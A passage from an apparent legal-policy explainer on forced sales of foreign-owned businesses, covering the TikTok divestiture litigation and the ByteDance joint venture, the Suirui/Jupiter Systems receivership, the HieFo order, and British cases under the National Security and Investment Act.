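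Deciding which test to use was harder. The law does not mention any topic or viewpoint, and the government gave two reasons for it. One was that China might collect data on tens of millions of Americans, which had nothing to do with content. The other did concern content, because the government feared that China might secretly manipulate what Americans saw, for instance about Taiwan. The majority assumed without deciding that strict scrutiny applied, and held that the law passed even that test. Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan agreed with the result but would have used intermediate scrutiny.

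On data, the judges cited evidence that China had stolen the financial records of 147 million Americans from a credit-reporting agency, and that Chinese law gives the authorities access to data held by Chinese companies. On manipulation, they pointed out that Americans could still post and watch as much Chinese propaganda as they liked after a sale. Congress had acted only against China's ability to manipulate the platform in secret.

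The challengers proposed several milder measures, but the court found them all less effective than a sale. It reasoned that disclosure would not remedy secret manipulation. A ban on collecting location and contact data would leave other data exposed, and the government could not monitor whether TikTok obeyed it. Project Texas would also have given officials the power to suspend a major communications platform, which the court thought would raise First Amendment problems of its own. On this reasoning, forcing an owner to sell can threaten free speech less than supervising the owner indefinitely.

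The court called its conclusion "fact-bound" and gave great weight to the years that Congress and two administrations had spent investigating TikTok and considering its proposals. A law that Congress passed in a hurry, without trying anything else first, would probably receive less deference.

### Equal protection, attainder and takings

TikTok argued that Congress had denied it equal protection by naming it in the law while leaving every other company to the general procedure. Courts normally accept any rational reason for treating businesses differently. The D.C. Circuit applies a stricter test when a law burdens a single publisher or broadcaster, requiring that the different treatment suitably further an appropriate government interest.

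TikTok relied on *News America Publishing v. FCC*, a 1988 case in which the same court struck down a statute about exceptions to the rule against owning a newspaper and a television station in the same market. The statute was worded generally but affected only Rupert Murdoch, and the only apparent difference between him and similar broadcasters was an accident of timing. The judges found that in TikTok's case the government had shown risks specific to the company. TikTok had also received more individual attention than a company designated under the general procedure would, including long negotiations with the executive branch.

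The attainder claim depended on whether the law was a punishment, since it plainly applied to a specific target. The government argued that the constitutional ban on bills of attainder does not protect corporations at all. The court assumed that it does, as it had in earlier cases, but said that judges must take account of the differences between companies and people. It then applied three tests:

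1. The historical test asks whether the burden resembles what legislatures used to impose as punishment.
2. The functional test asks whether the law, given the type and severity of the burden, can reasonably be said to further a purpose other than punishment.
3. The motivational test asks whether the legislative record shows that Congress intended to punish.

TikTok argued mainly from history, comparing the law to two traditional punishments, confiscating a person's property and barring him from his profession. The court answered that a sale is not a confiscation. It found a closer parallel in laws that keep companies out of particular lines of business, which it had upheld in two 1990s cases brought by the telephone company BellSouth. ByteDance could also lift the prohibition at any time by selling, and a burden the target can always escape does not fit the historical meaning of punishment.

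To win on the functional test, TikTok had to show a burden so excessive that nobody could believe the law's stated aim; a disproportionate burden was not enough. The judges accepted that Congress wanted to remove a future risk. They had reasoned the same way in 2018, when they upheld a law that removed the software of Kaspersky, a Russia-based company, from federal computers. The motivational test is decisive only with "unmistakable evidence" of an intent to punish. A few hostile remarks by members of Congress are not enough, and TikTok did not come close to meeting the standard.

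This ruling is less helpful to a government that wants to remove a person. The law named two companies but not Yiming Zhang, who still owned 21 percent of ByteDance. The judges rejected the comparison with a ban on practicing a profession partly because companies and human beings are so different. A founder whom Congress forced out by name could make that comparison more convincingly.

TikTok argued that the law was a "per se" taking, meaning one that automatically requires compensation. A regulation is a per se taking if it forces an owner to accept a physical invasion of his property or deprives him of all economically beneficial use of it. TikTok said the law would destroy its American business because a sale was impossible in practice.

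The court disagreed, because ByteDance could spin off TikTok worldwide or sell the American part. The main obstacle seemed to be China's export restrictions, and the judges refused to let a foreign adversary make an American law unconstitutional by obstructing it. Even without the recommendation algorithm, TikTok had software, users, a brand and goodwill to sell. This reasoning rebuts a claim of total loss but leaves open whether an owner forced to sell quickly at a low price could demand compensation for the difference.

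### Could Congress make Jeff Bezos sell the *Washington Post*?

The Supreme Court heard the free-speech case on January 10, 2025, nine days before the prohibition was due to begin. TikTok's lawyer, Noel Francisco, argued that the government's reasoning would also apply to American owners. According to the transcript, he asked the justices to suppose that China used its leverage over Jeff Bezos's international businesses to dictate the front page of the *Washington Post*, which Bezos owns. He said the government surely could not tell Bezos to sell the newspaper or shut it down, because that would violate the newspaper's rights as well as his. Francisco argued that the law harmed TikTok in the same way, by making its survival depend on what ByteDance did.

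Chief Justice John Roberts objected that Francisco was ignoring Congress's finding that Chinese law requires ByteDance to help with intelligence work. Francisco replied that even if China had taken Bezos's children hostage and fully controlled what the *Post* printed, he did not think Congress could order a sale, though perhaps it could make the newspaper disclose the coercion.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor was willing to accept that the *Post* had a First Amendment right to promote Chinese policy. But she said the government might still have a compelling reason to stop people from speaking under criminal threats, whatever they were saying. Francisco conceded that preventing such coercion would be a compelling interest, but he thought the government should use laws that do not target speakers, such as the Trading with the Enemy Act or sanctions.

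Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw a different weakness in the comparison. A dispute over which articles the *Post* printed would clearly be about content. But TikTok wanted to keep using a particular algorithm, and the government did not care which videos the algorithm displayed. The government feared secret manipulation by China, and Francisco agreed that TikTok was not asking to engage in that.

Barrett later asked Jeffrey Fisher, the lawyer for the video makers, whether people who wanted to read the *Post* or write for it could sue if Congress forced its sale for suspect reasons and neither Bezos nor the newspaper challenged it. Fisher believed they could. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript US Supreme Court Oral Argument on TikTok*, he had already said that people who posted on X would have a First Amendment claim if Congress made its owner sell because it did not like him. Justice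 Clarence Thomas replied that one could have said the same about the breakup of AT&T. Fisher answered that the reason for the sale matters, and he agreed with Justice Neil Gorsuch that antitrust divestitures are different because they are not motivated by content.

The most useful exchange for American owners was between Justice Samuel Alito and Elizabeth Prelogar, the solicitor general, who represented the government. Alito asked about a platform with no foreign connection, owned by a very rich American corporation that Congress thought was trying to undermine the United States. Prelogar said that strict scrutiny would apply if Congress disagreed with the company's viewpoints or content. When Alito suggested that the case would be "an entirely different thing" with an American corporation, she answered, "Exactly." She also said that courts might more readily suspect that a law about a newspaper's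 owner targeted content, because people expect a newspaper to reflect its publisher's views.

Prelogar's answer does not bind the courts or later administrations. It also concerned a law that Congress passed because it disliked what a company might publish, so it does not settle which test would apply if Congress acted against an American owner for a reason unrelated to speech.

The Bezos example is somewhat plausible, because the law's definition might cover a social network whose American owner ran it on orders from Beijing. The Supreme Court did not mention the example in its opinion.

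### The Supreme Court's narrower ruling

On January 17, a week after the argument, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, as the D.C. Circuit had, but in a narrower ruling.

| Question | D.C. Circuit | Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|
| Does the First Amendment apply? | Yes | Assumed, not decided |
| Which test? | Strict scrutiny, assumed | Intermediate scrutiny |
| Does concern about data justify the law? | Yes | Yes, on its own |
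| Does concern about secret manipulation justify it? | Yes | Not decided |

TikTok had not found any case in which the Court treated a rule about corporate control as a direct regulation of speech, and the justices hesitated to set that precedent. But an effective ban on a platform with 170 million American users clearly burdened those users' speech. The Court therefore assumed that the First Amendment applied and asked whether the law satisfied it.

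The justices chose intermediate scrutiny because the law did not depend on content. TikTok could not have escaped it by publishing different videos, and the goal of keeping data from China did not imply disagreement with anything on the platform. The Court acknowledged that laws aimed at one speaker are often a disguised way to control content. But it held that TikTok's special characteristics, mainly China's ability to use its control over the platform to collect data on so many people, justified treating it differently.

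TikTok did not seriously dispute how much data it collected, but argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways to spy. The Court replied that Congress may act on reasonable predictions, and that China had spent years building data sets on Americans. The law could apply to TikTok even though other apps collected similar data, because Congress need not solve a whole problem at once. The government also did not have to choose the least restrictive solution, which strict scrutiny would have required.

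That left the argument that the government's concern about manipulation tainted the whole law. The Court concluded that Congress would have passed the law for data security alone. It noted that the House committee's report focused overwhelmingly on data, and it was reluctant to examine the motives behind a law that had passed the House by 352 to 65 and the Senate by 79 to 18. TikTok objected that data security could not explain why the law also forbids cooperation on the recommendation algorithm. The Court accepted the government's explanation that ByteDance used American data to train the algorithm in China and had refused to stop.

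The Court stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its decision. It had ruled within a month of taking the case, and only on the law as it applied to these challengers. It found the law justified because of TikTok's size, the data it collected and the risk that a foreign adversary could control it, and a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate analysis. The decision is therefore weak support for a similar law against an American owner without such a foreign link.

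Two justices wrote separately. Sotomayor agreed that the law was constitutional, but she thought the Court should have decided that the First Amendment applied instead of assuming it, because earlier cases left no doubt that it did.

Gorsuch agreed only with the result. He was glad that the Court had not endorsed the government's argument about manipulation, writing that "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" He also approved of its refusal to consider classified evidence that the challengers' lawyers could not see, and he seriously doubted that the law was neutral about content. He voted to uphold the law anyway because TikTok could collect information even about people who did not use the app, through its users' contact lists, and because the government had spent years exploring alternatives before choosing such a drastic remedy. He added that the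 short time he had to decide left him less certain than he would have liked.

### The president suspends enforcement

The justices had also discussed what would happen if the next president did not enforce the law. According to a Tech Policy Press transcript, Prelogar told Justice Brett Kavanaugh that presidents generally have discretion over enforcement. She thought app stores and hosting companies that had relied on a president's promise would have a strong defense under the Due Process Clause if a later government sued them. Kavanaugh doubted that companies would take such a large risk without complete assurance. Sotomayor asked whether a new president could change the fact that the companies were breaking the law. Prelogar agreed that he could not, and said that the government would have five years to sue.

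On January 18, 2025, TikTok suspended its American service, and Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. A few hours later Trump, who was about to return to office, promised to extend the deadline, and TikTok came back. On January 20 he signed the first of five orders that delayed the law and told the attorney general not to enforce it. Tan, Reid and Doe (2026), in *Procedural Motions (1) for Leave to File Amended Petition*, list the orders in a lawsuit against the president:

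| Date of order | Length of delay |
|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 75 days |
| April 4, 2025 | 75 days |
| June 19, 2025 | 90 days |
| September 16, 2025 | 90 days |
| September 25, 2025 | 120 days |

Trump signed the fifth order nine days after the fourth, so most of the fourth delay overlapped with the fifth. The last delay was due to end on January 23, 2026, about a year after the prohibition began.

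These orders are hard to defend as extensions under the law. Congress allowed only one extension, of up to 90 days, and according to the petition, Trump never made the required certifications. Even the first order came a day after the deadline, and Prelogar had declined to say whether a president could extend a deadline that had already passed.

The better defense is that the president was using his ordinary discretion over enforcement. Governments cannot pursue every violation, and courts seldom make them sue. But Trump went beyond choosing among cases when he suspended the law for its main target for a year. Congress had written that the attorney general "shall" investigate possible violations and "shall" pursue enforcement when she finds one. Tan, Reid and Doe argue that these words impose a duty, since the law's next paragraph says only that she "may" go to court. The government could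 reply that she keeps most of her discretion if she can choose whether to sue.

Neither defense made it lawful to distribute the app. The five-year limit gives a future administration until January 2030, a year after Trump's term ends, to sue over a violation that occurred on January 19, 2025. The April order also said the Justice Department would not enforce the law even after the delay expired. The petitioners read this as an indefinite suspension, though it may have been meant only to protect companies for what they did during the delay. Either way, the app stores and hosting companies were relying on the president's assurances and on a due-process defense they had not yet had to test.

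### The joint venture

In his order of September 25, 2025, Trump determined that a planned sale would count as a qualified divestiture once the parties had signed the agreements to carry it out. The petition says the order did not specify the assets or the buyers. On January 22, 2026, the day before the last delay was due to end, a new company called TikTok USDS Joint Venture announced that the parties had reached a deal. As Tan, Reid and Doe describe it, the ownership is as follows:

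| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| ByteDance | 19.9% |
| Oracle, the software company | 15% |
| Silver Lake, an American investment firm | 15% |
| MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi | 15% |
| Other investors, including affiliates of Susquehanna and General Atlantic, and Michael Dell | 35.1% |

ByteDance is the largest single owner listed, with a share just below the law's 20 percent limit on combined holdings from adversary countries. If ByteDance's share counts toward that limit, another 0.1 percent owned by Chinese investors would reach it.

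The ban on any "operational relationship" is a more serious problem. ByteDance still owns the recommendation algorithm and licenses it to the joint venture, which retrains, tests and updates it on American users' data. ByteDance's American subsidiaries run e-commerce, advertising and marketing, and manage how the American app works with TikTok elsewhere. Shou Chew, the chief executive of TikTok's global business, sits on the joint venture's board. This account relies on the petition's description of the venture's own announcements. The petitioners also allege that the two sides still share software and staff, and that ByteDance employees still receive aggregated data on American users.

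The president has accepted a deal that leaves the algorithm with ByteDance. Retraining the algorithm on data stored in the United States could reduce the risk, especially if the American version no longer needs updates from China. But the law forbids "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm", so the government would have to argue that licensing an algorithm is different from cooperating in its operation. In January 2025 Prelogar told the Supreme Court that ByteDance and its American subsidiary could not keep refining the algorithm without exchanging large amounts of data. The Court relied on a similar explanation when it upheld the ban on cooperation.

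ByteDance therefore kept part of TikTok, while Kunlun had to sell all of Grindr. The petitioners allege that the price was too low and that Trump rejected an offer $6 billion higher because the winning investors had given money to his political projects or invested in his businesses. No court has examined these allegations. Trump publicly took credit for the deal and thanked President Xi Jinping of China for approving it.

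The law let the president decide which sale was good enough, and in practice he also decided whether to enforce the law. This allowed him to keep TikTok running until there was a deal with terms and buyers he accepted. Congress had meant the deadline to put pressure on ByteDance, but it gave the president bargaining power instead. A less friendly president could have enforced the law on the first day and rejected the same deal. An owner facing such a law therefore has to worry about his relations with the president as well as what the law says.

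### Tan v. Trump

ByteDance, the new investors and the app stores all benefited from the delays or the deal, so they had no reason to challenge them. The challenge came from two software engineers in California, Zhaocheng Anthony Tan and Garrett Reid, who filed a petition in the D.C. Circuit on March 5, 2026. Tan owns shares in Alphabet and Reid in Meta, both of which compete with TikTok. The court later let them add a former ByteDance employee, who appears as John Doe because he fears the Chinese government would retaliate against him or his family.

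According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, the challengers want the court to declare the extensions and the approval of the sale unlawful and to order the attorney general to carry out the investigations the law requires. They have not asked for damages.

The government moved to dismiss the case on May 21. It argued first that the petitioners lacked standing, the kind of personal injury that allows someone to sue. A shareholder usually cannot sue over harm to the company, and the government called the alleged losses speculative. It attributed the loss of Doe's job to decisions by others. The petitioners replied that they had lost money and that ByteDance was still receiving their data unlawfully. The data claim seems more promising than the share-price claim, since the law was meant to keep such data from ByteDance. But Reid would still have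 to show that his own data was at risk and that a ruling against the government would help.

The government also argued that the petition was filed too late. The law allows 90 days to challenge a decision, and the government says the last decision a court could review was Trump's order of September 25, 2025. That period would have ended on December 24, about four weeks before the joint venture announced the completed deal. The petitioners count from January 22, 2026, when Trump announced his approval. If the government is right, a president could approve a sale in outline, wait three months, and then settle the details when it was too late for anyone to challenge them in court.

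On July 20, 2026, two judges referred the motion to dismiss to the panel that will hear the whole case. In mid-November, the Clearinghouse docket still listed the case as ongoing, with no ruling on whether the petitioners could sue or whether the president had broken the law.

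## 2025 to 2026: Jupiter Systems, HieFo and the first enforcement in court

In February 2026, less than three weeks after the TikTok joint venture announced its deal, the Justice Department sued to make another Chinese owner sell a company. *United States v. Suirui* is the first lawsuit to enforce a presidential order under Section 721. It concerns Jupiter Systems, a California maker of video-wall equipment with about 30 employees, whose owner had not sold it almost seven months after the order.

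### A purchase that nobody reported

Jupiter makes processors that combine many data feeds on a wall of screens. Every branch of the US military bought them, according to The Wire China, whose reporters examined more than 500 pages of filings, court records and correspondence. The Army spent just over $46,000 on Jupiter products from 2023 to 2024, but it used Jupiter software in 40 of its systems.

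Suirui, a video-conferencing company in Beijing, bought Jupiter from a subsidiary of Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, for $7.5 million on February 28, 2020. Suirui's founder, Shu Cheng, wanted an established Western hardware brand, and Jupiter was the cheapest one Foxconn had. Suirui disclosed the purchase in a securities filing, but neither company told CFIUS. A person familiar with the matter told The Wire China that Suirui thought the deal was too small to justify the potential cost of complying with the committee's process.

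Witnesses disagree about what Suirui did with Jupiter after acquiring it. Sidney Rittenberg Jr., whom Suirui made chief executive of Jupiter, said Shu pressed him for software code and customer data. He said he refused because Suirui's links to Chinese state companies and military projects would endanger Jupiter's American customers. Rittenberg resigned after Shu called a board meeting in late 2023 to demote him. Justin Shong, then head of sales, said Suirui gained access to Jupiter's entire system under the next chief executive.

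Matt Pestana, Jupiter's senior director of operations, contradicted this in court, saying that Suirui monitored Jupiter's finances but did not try to obtain or change its technical data. None of the three is a neutral witness, since Rittenberg had quarreled with Shu, Shong describes himself as loyal to Rittenberg, and Pestana was still working for Jupiter. When a lawyer asked a CFIUS official in court whether anyone had breached a system through Jupiter's products, she said she could not discuss it without revealing classified information.

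Suirui and Jupiter told CFIUS that Jupiter's products had contained two parts from China before the purchase and more than 20 by January 2025. A previously dormant subsidiary in Shenzhen grew from no staff in 2020 to 33 in 2023, though the companies said most of them had no access to Jupiter's software code.

### From conditions to an order

CFIUS first tried to contact Jupiter in March 2024, but its emails bounced because it had sent them to Rittenberg. The Jupiter deal was one of 98 unreported deals that the committee looked into that year, and one of 12 for which it requested a filing. The companies filed in October, and on December 30 CFIUS told Jupiter that Suirui's ownership was a security risk. One of its main concerns was China Mobile, a state-owned telecom company that the Defense Department had designated a Chinese military company. China Mobile held 8.9 percent of Suirui and could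 appoint one of its directors.

The committee first proposed a mitigation agreement that would have let Suirui keep Jupiter, but only as a passive owner with restricted access to the company's products, data and systems. The agreement would also have required Jupiter to have US citizens as its top executives, have independent auditors check its cybersecurity, and publicly disclose its foreign ownership. Suirui and Jupiter rejected these terms.

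According to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Suirui Group Co., Ltd* (2026), the complaint that opened the lawsuit, CFIUS then rejected the companies' notice because they had answered its questions late. The companies refused to file another, so the Treasury opened a review itself on April 7, 2025. During that review, CFIUS concluded that conditions were no longer enough and that Suirui had to give up the purchase. CFIUS offered terms for a voluntary exit, as it had with Grindr's owner, but Suirui declined.

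The complaint gives no reason for the change from conditions to a sale. A likely reason is that a mitigation agreement depends on the owner's cooperation, and the government says Suirui had stopped cooperating. Suirui and Jupiter say they did cooperate.

On July 8, 2025, Trump gave Suirui 120 days to dispose of all its interests in Jupiter. The order immediately barred Suirui's staff from certain nonpublic information unless CFIUS approved their access, and it gave the committee 30 days to object to any buyer. It did not affect Jupiter's small shareholders. Suirui had earlier transferred 5.4 percent of the shares to a former chief executive and 1.2 percent to the firm Europa Partners, and both could keep them.

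### Seven months without a sale

In AVNetwork's *Suirui International Required to Divest 2020 Acquisition of Jupiter Systems*, Jupiter's side called the deadline "incredibly short" and said that such sales normally take six or 12 months. Suirui asked in September for 90 more days and got 60. On January 2, 2026, officials extended the deadline again, to February 3. They warned that they would consider more time only if Suirui produced a comprehensive term sheet for a sale by January 20, and it did not. Suirui had 210 days in total, within the range that Jupiter's side had called normal.

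Jupiter held unsuccessful talks with at least three companies from the United Arab Emirates. Court filings also show that Suirui rejected a proposal from NanoLumens, an American company, to buy Jupiter for less than $10.5 million. A price somewhat below that figure would still have been more than Suirui had paid. The chief executive of NanoLumens, however, described limited exploratory discussions that ended without formal negotiations.

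The Chinese government was one obstacle to a sale. Pestana testified that Suirui did not expect Beijing to approve a sale to an American company. Shu told US officials that after every meeting with them he reported to the Chinese authorities. He also wrote that Beijing was paying as much attention to Jupiter as to the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing's proposed sale of his Panama ports. Suirui had to find a buyer that both governments would accept. But if Beijing's refusal were enough to excuse a company from selling, China could block any American order to sell by withholding its approval.

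The order also hurt Jupiter's business. In October 2025 Pestana told CFIUS that the Air Force had suspended purchases of Jupiter's products and had cited Trump's order. At one point the company had only two weeks of cash left.

### What each side asked the court to do

Noah Berman, one of the reporters on the investigation, says in The Wire China's *Whatever Happened to Jupiter?* that owners had historically complied when a president ordered them to sell. ByteDance is an exception, but the government had never sued to enforce the order against it. The government sued Suirui and Jupiter on February 9, 2026, six days after the last deadline.

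The Justice Department asked the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to order the sale. Soon afterward it also asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case is under way, to put Jupiter under a receiver. A receiver is a person whom a court appoints to run a company in place of its owner. To get a preliminary injunction, the government had to show that:

- it was likely to win the case;
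- it would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction;
- the balance of hardships was in its favor;
- the injunction would serve the public interest.

Both sides agreed that no court could review the president's findings and that Suirui had not sold Jupiter. According to the Congressional Research Service, the companies defended themselves mainly on other grounds. They argued that CFIUS had denied them due process by giving them only a summary of its evidence. They said there was no irreparable harm, because Suirui had owned Jupiter for six years and the government had not shown that it had done anything to damage national security. They also argued that a receiver would disrupt the business and that the request for one was already making it harder to find a buyer.

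The government replied that the judge could not consider the due-process argument, because Section 721 sends all challenges to the D.C. Circuit. On this reading, an owner who had not sued there first could lose a company in a trial court without being able to raise a constitutional defense. The companies answered that the provision applies only to lawsuits that owners bring. They cited a recent Supreme Court statement that barring defendants from contesting the legality of orders enforced against them "raises significant questions under the Due Process Clause."

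### Why the judge appointed a receiver

Judge Amir Ali granted the injunction on May 26, 2026. He agreed with the companies that nothing in Section 721 prevents an owner from raising constitutional defenses when the government sues to enforce an order. An owner can therefore wait for the government to sue and then argue that the procedure was unfair, but it can't ask the court to decide whether it is really a threat to national security.

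The companies' due-process defense failed. After the *Ralls* ruling, CFIUS began sending owners "due process letters", which set out its concerns and, as far as possible, the unclassified information behind them. *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026), by Freshfields, a law firm that advises companies on CFIUS reviews, calls the case the first real judicial test of this practice. Ali found that the letters had disclosed the committee's concerns and the unclassified evidence, and that Suirui and Jupiter had been able to respond. Because the ruling was preliminary, he decided only that the government would probably win on this point.

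The dispute over the letters could matter in later cases. *Ralls* entitles an owner to the unclassified evidence the government relies on. If CFIUS can satisfy *Ralls* by describing that evidence in a letter, it decides how much detail the owner sees, and the owner can't easily show that a description is misleading without the underlying documents. Ali was satisfied with what these letters contained, but a court could find vaguer ones inadequate.

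According to Freshfields, Ali held that the government had to support its claim of irreparable harm with more than an assertion, even though the president's findings were not open to review. But the government did not have to prove any misconduct. In Ali's view, the risk came from Suirui's control of Jupiter. He pointed to Jupiter's sales to the military and to Chinese laws that require companies to share information with their government on demand. Someone could put vulnerabilities into Jupiter's hardware or software and exploit data on its customers' systems.

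This is why the conflicting testimony about software code had so little effect on the outcome. A foreign owner also can't answer the government's case by pointing to years of good behavior, because the court considers what the owner could do in the future. The approach is reasonable for military equipment, where waiting for proof of sabotage could be disastrous, but it leaves an owner with almost nothing to rebut except the claim that it has control.

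The government's own purchases were the most awkward evidence against its claim of urgency. Part of the Defense Department bought Jupiter processors for a military installation in December 2025 and again in March 2026, a month after the government sued. The buyers may have trusted the access controls that Jupiter introduced after Trump's order. But if those controls worked well enough for a military installation, it is less clear that containing the danger required a receiver.

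Ali rejected the argument that the government's delay showed the threat was not imminent. He found that officials had followed an orderly process and sued promptly once Suirui missed the final deadline. He accepted that a receiver might harm the business, but held Suirui partly responsible because of its "extensive opportunities to divest". He cited the missed deadlines, the lack of an acceptable proposal, Suirui's limits on potential buyers, and its coordination with the Chinese government.

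The judge considered monitoring, reporting requirements and more time, but each would have left Suirui in charge. He called a receivership extraordinary, but noted that Congress had authorized courts to order a sale, which is more drastic. He largely adopted the government's proposed terms because the companies, instead of suggesting changes, had insisted that Suirui keep control. Suirui lost control of Jupiter but still owned it, much like Montgomery Ward's shareholders in 1944, though this time the loss of control was a step toward a permanent sale.

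### The receiver runs short of cash

The receiver, Bradley Sharp, heads a corporate restructuring firm. The day after his appointment, he told Jupiter's employees that he was in charge and suspended two managers who also worked for Suirui, including the chief executive, Jay Xia. In a public message, Jupiter Systems (2026) told customers that it was open and "operating as usual."

*Suirui And Jupiter Systems Appeal Injunction, Receiver Order* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on May 29 that the companies had appealed. On June 3 Ali refused to suspend the receivership during the appeal. A week later the companies answered the complaint, denying they had broken the law. They repeated the due-process defense, argued that the receivership went further than any legitimate security concern required, and claimed an unlawful taking. The appeal concerns only whether Ali should have appointed a receiver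 at this stage. He still has to decide whether to order the sale.

On June 17 Sharp reported that Jupiter would probably run out of cash by mid-July. In August The Wire China reported that the company had recently had less than $1 million in the bank and was close to bankruptcy. The only offer of help it could find came from its owner, Suirui, whose influence the receivership was supposed to end.

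Freshfields argues that Suirui probably made Jupiter's finances worse by refusing to sell voluntarily, and that quiet, negotiated sales protect a company's value better. Grindr's owner made a large profit from such a sale, but Grindr was a growing app with millions of users, while Jupiter's revenue had peaked at about $26 million in the early 2010s. The government's order also added to Jupiter's difficulties by causing at least one of the company's main customers to stop buying. If Jupiter fails, Suirui will lose its investment and the military will lose a supplier it has used for more than two decades.

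Jupiter was still operating in the fall. It had introduced a new 92-inch display in July, and in October it announced that it had renewed its federal vendor registration until October 2027. In late November, its *Jupiter News* page carried no announcement of a sale. These notices give little indication of whether the company could pay its debts.

### HieFo and the citizenship of one founder

On January 2, 2026, the day officials gave Suirui its second extension, Trump ordered another company, HieFo, to sell within 180 days the chip business it had bought from EMCORE, an American company. A Chinese citizen and an American founded HieFo, a Delaware corporation based in California. It had paid $2.92 million for the business, less than half of what Suirui had paid for Jupiter.

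Suirui was plainly a foreign buyer, with its headquarters in Beijing and a state-owned company among its shareholders. HieFo is an American corporation, but it came under Section 721 as a foreign person because a Chinese citizen controls it, whether or not a Chinese company or government agency owned any part of it.

HieFo's American co-founder did not change this result, because the test is whether a foreign person has control, even if Americans also own shares or help to run the company. The outcome would probably have been different if the Chinese founder had become a US citizen before the purchase. Xia, whom Suirui appointed as Jupiter's chief executive, was born in Beijing but became a US citizen in 2000. If he had bought EMCORE's chip business for himself, without foreign backers, he would not have been a foreign person.

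The covered transaction was HieFo's purchase of an existing American business, not the founding of HieFo. Trump therefore ordered the company to give up what it had bought from EMCORE, but did not order its Chinese founder to sell his shares in HieFo.

The order made an exception for the US nationals on HieFo's board, most likely because Section 721 concerns what a foreign person might do with an American business, and an American director is not a foreign person. Such an exception is also practical, because somebody has to run the chip business and arrange its sale while the foreign owner's influence is restricted.

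Despite this exception, an American who founds a company with a foreign partner can lose the company's main business because of the partner's citizenship. At Jupiter, the minority shareholders could keep their shares because the order applied only to Suirui's stake. At HieFo, the company itself was the prohibited owner, so it had to give up the whole chip business. Any American shareholders would lose their part of that business, just as the Chinese founder would, although they would share in the sale price.

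HieFo's 180 days ended on July 1, 2026, unless CFIUS granted an extension, as it had for Suirui. It is unclear whether HieFo has sold the business. A private company has no general duty to announce such a sale, and CFIUS is bound by confidentiality, so a sale could happen without the public knowing.

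## 2021 to 2026: forced sales in Britain, the Netherlands and China

HieFo came under Section 721 only because one of its founders was a Chinese citizen. The British government could review the same kind of purchase even if both founders were British. Dutch authorities have acted against a chipmaker's owner and chief executive under laws that can apply without a foreigner or an acquisition. China, like the United States, can intervene only when an investor is foreign, but in 2026 it undid the sale of a company that had already moved to Singapore.

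### Britain: buyers of any nationality

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 took effect in January 2022. It lets a minister intervene after a "trigger event", which gives somebody control over a company or over an asset such as land or intellectual property. For a company, a trigger event occurs if a buyer:

- raises its share of the stock or votes above 25 percent, above 50 percent, or to 75 percent or more;
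- gains enough votes to pass or block company resolutions;
- gains material influence over the company's policy.

None of these depends on the buyer's nationality, whereas CFIUS can review an acquisition only if a foreign person takes part. Nationality can still matter when officials judge how much risk the buyer poses.

In the most sensitive sectors, a buyer must get approval before crossing one of the share or voting thresholds, and a purchase without approval is legally void. The original regulations listed 17 such sectors, including certain uses of AI. In other cases the buyer can choose whether to notify the government. The minister can call in a deal for review within six months of becoming aware of it, but no later than five years after it happened. The five-year limit does not apply if the buyer skipped a mandatory notification. A full assessment takes 30 working days, which the minister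 can extend by 45, or by more if the buyer agrees.

Before ordering a sale, the minister must conclude, on the balance of probabilities, that the trigger event has created a risk to national security, and must reasonably consider the order necessary and proportionate. As written, this test is stricter than the "might" standard in Section 721.

### Newport Wafer Fab, Upp and the courts

The Act also covers deals made from November 12, 2020, the day after the government introduced the bill. Two of the best-known forced sales involved purchases made between that date and the Act's entry into force.

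In July 2021 Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, raised its stake in Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory in South Wales, from 14 to 100 percent. In November 2022 the British government ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86 percent. It was concerned that advanced chip work might resume at the site under Nexperia, and that the location would give the company access to the expertise of nearby chip firms. A year later Vishay, an American manufacturer, agreed to buy the factory for $177 million.

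In December 2022 the government ordered the investment firm LetterOne to sell Upp, a small broadband provider in eastern England that it had bought in January 2021. LetterOne is based in Luxembourg, but its founders included Russian businessmen whom Britain had sanctioned after the invasion of Ukraine. Virgin Media O2, a British telecom company, bought Upp in 2023.

LetterOne challenged the order in the High Court and lost in November 2024. The court gave the minister wide latitude to assess the threat and found that LetterOne had received enough information to respond. It also rejected LetterOne's argument that forcing the sale without compensation violated its property rights.

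Ashurst's *High Court rejects second judicial review challenge of NSIA final order* describes the next case, over the chip company Future Technology Devices International (FTDI). A holding company owned by Chinese funds bought most of FTDI in December 2021. Mr Justice Butcher recounts in *FTDI Holding Limited, R (on the application of) v Chancellor* that on November 5, 2024, almost three years later, the government ordered the holding company to sell its stake. The holding company sued four weeks later. The court refused it temporary relief in January 2025 and upheld the order on July 25. One issue was when the six-month period for calling in a deal begins. Ashurst notes that it begins with the government's "awareness" of the deal, so a deal that officials have not noticed can stay open to review for much longer than six months.

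British courts can examine the minister's decision itself, which Section 721 does not allow American courts to do. This difference has not yet helped the owners much, since they lost both of these cases.

### British buyers and British founders

The government does review British buyers under the Act. In the year to March 2024, it called in 41 deals, and buyers associated with Britain took part in 39 percent of them. That was almost the same share as for buyers associated with China, although British buyers make many more of the purchases that the government hears about.

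A review can also end in conditions, even for a British buyer. In 2022 the London private equity firm Epiris bought Sepura, which makes radios for the emergency services, from the Chinese company Hytera. Epiris could keep Sepura, but the government imposed conditions to protect sensitive technology and keep maintenance work in Britain. The forced sales of Newport Wafer Fab, Upp and FTDI all involved owners with links to China or Russia.

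British nationality therefore does not protect a founder, but founders usually fall outside the Act because it covers only acquisitions. A founder who has held 60 percent of a company since its first day has not acquired control from anyone, so the minister has nothing to review, even if the company later becomes important to national security.

This protection can disappear when a founder's stake changes. If a founder with 45 percent buys out a partner with 10 percent, the founder's stake passes 50 percent, which is a trigger event. The Act has also covered reorganizations within a corporate group, so moving the founder's shares into a new holding company might be a trigger event too. The minister would still have to show that the risk arose from the change, which would be difficult if the same person had been running the company all along.

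### The Dutch minister's order against Nexperia

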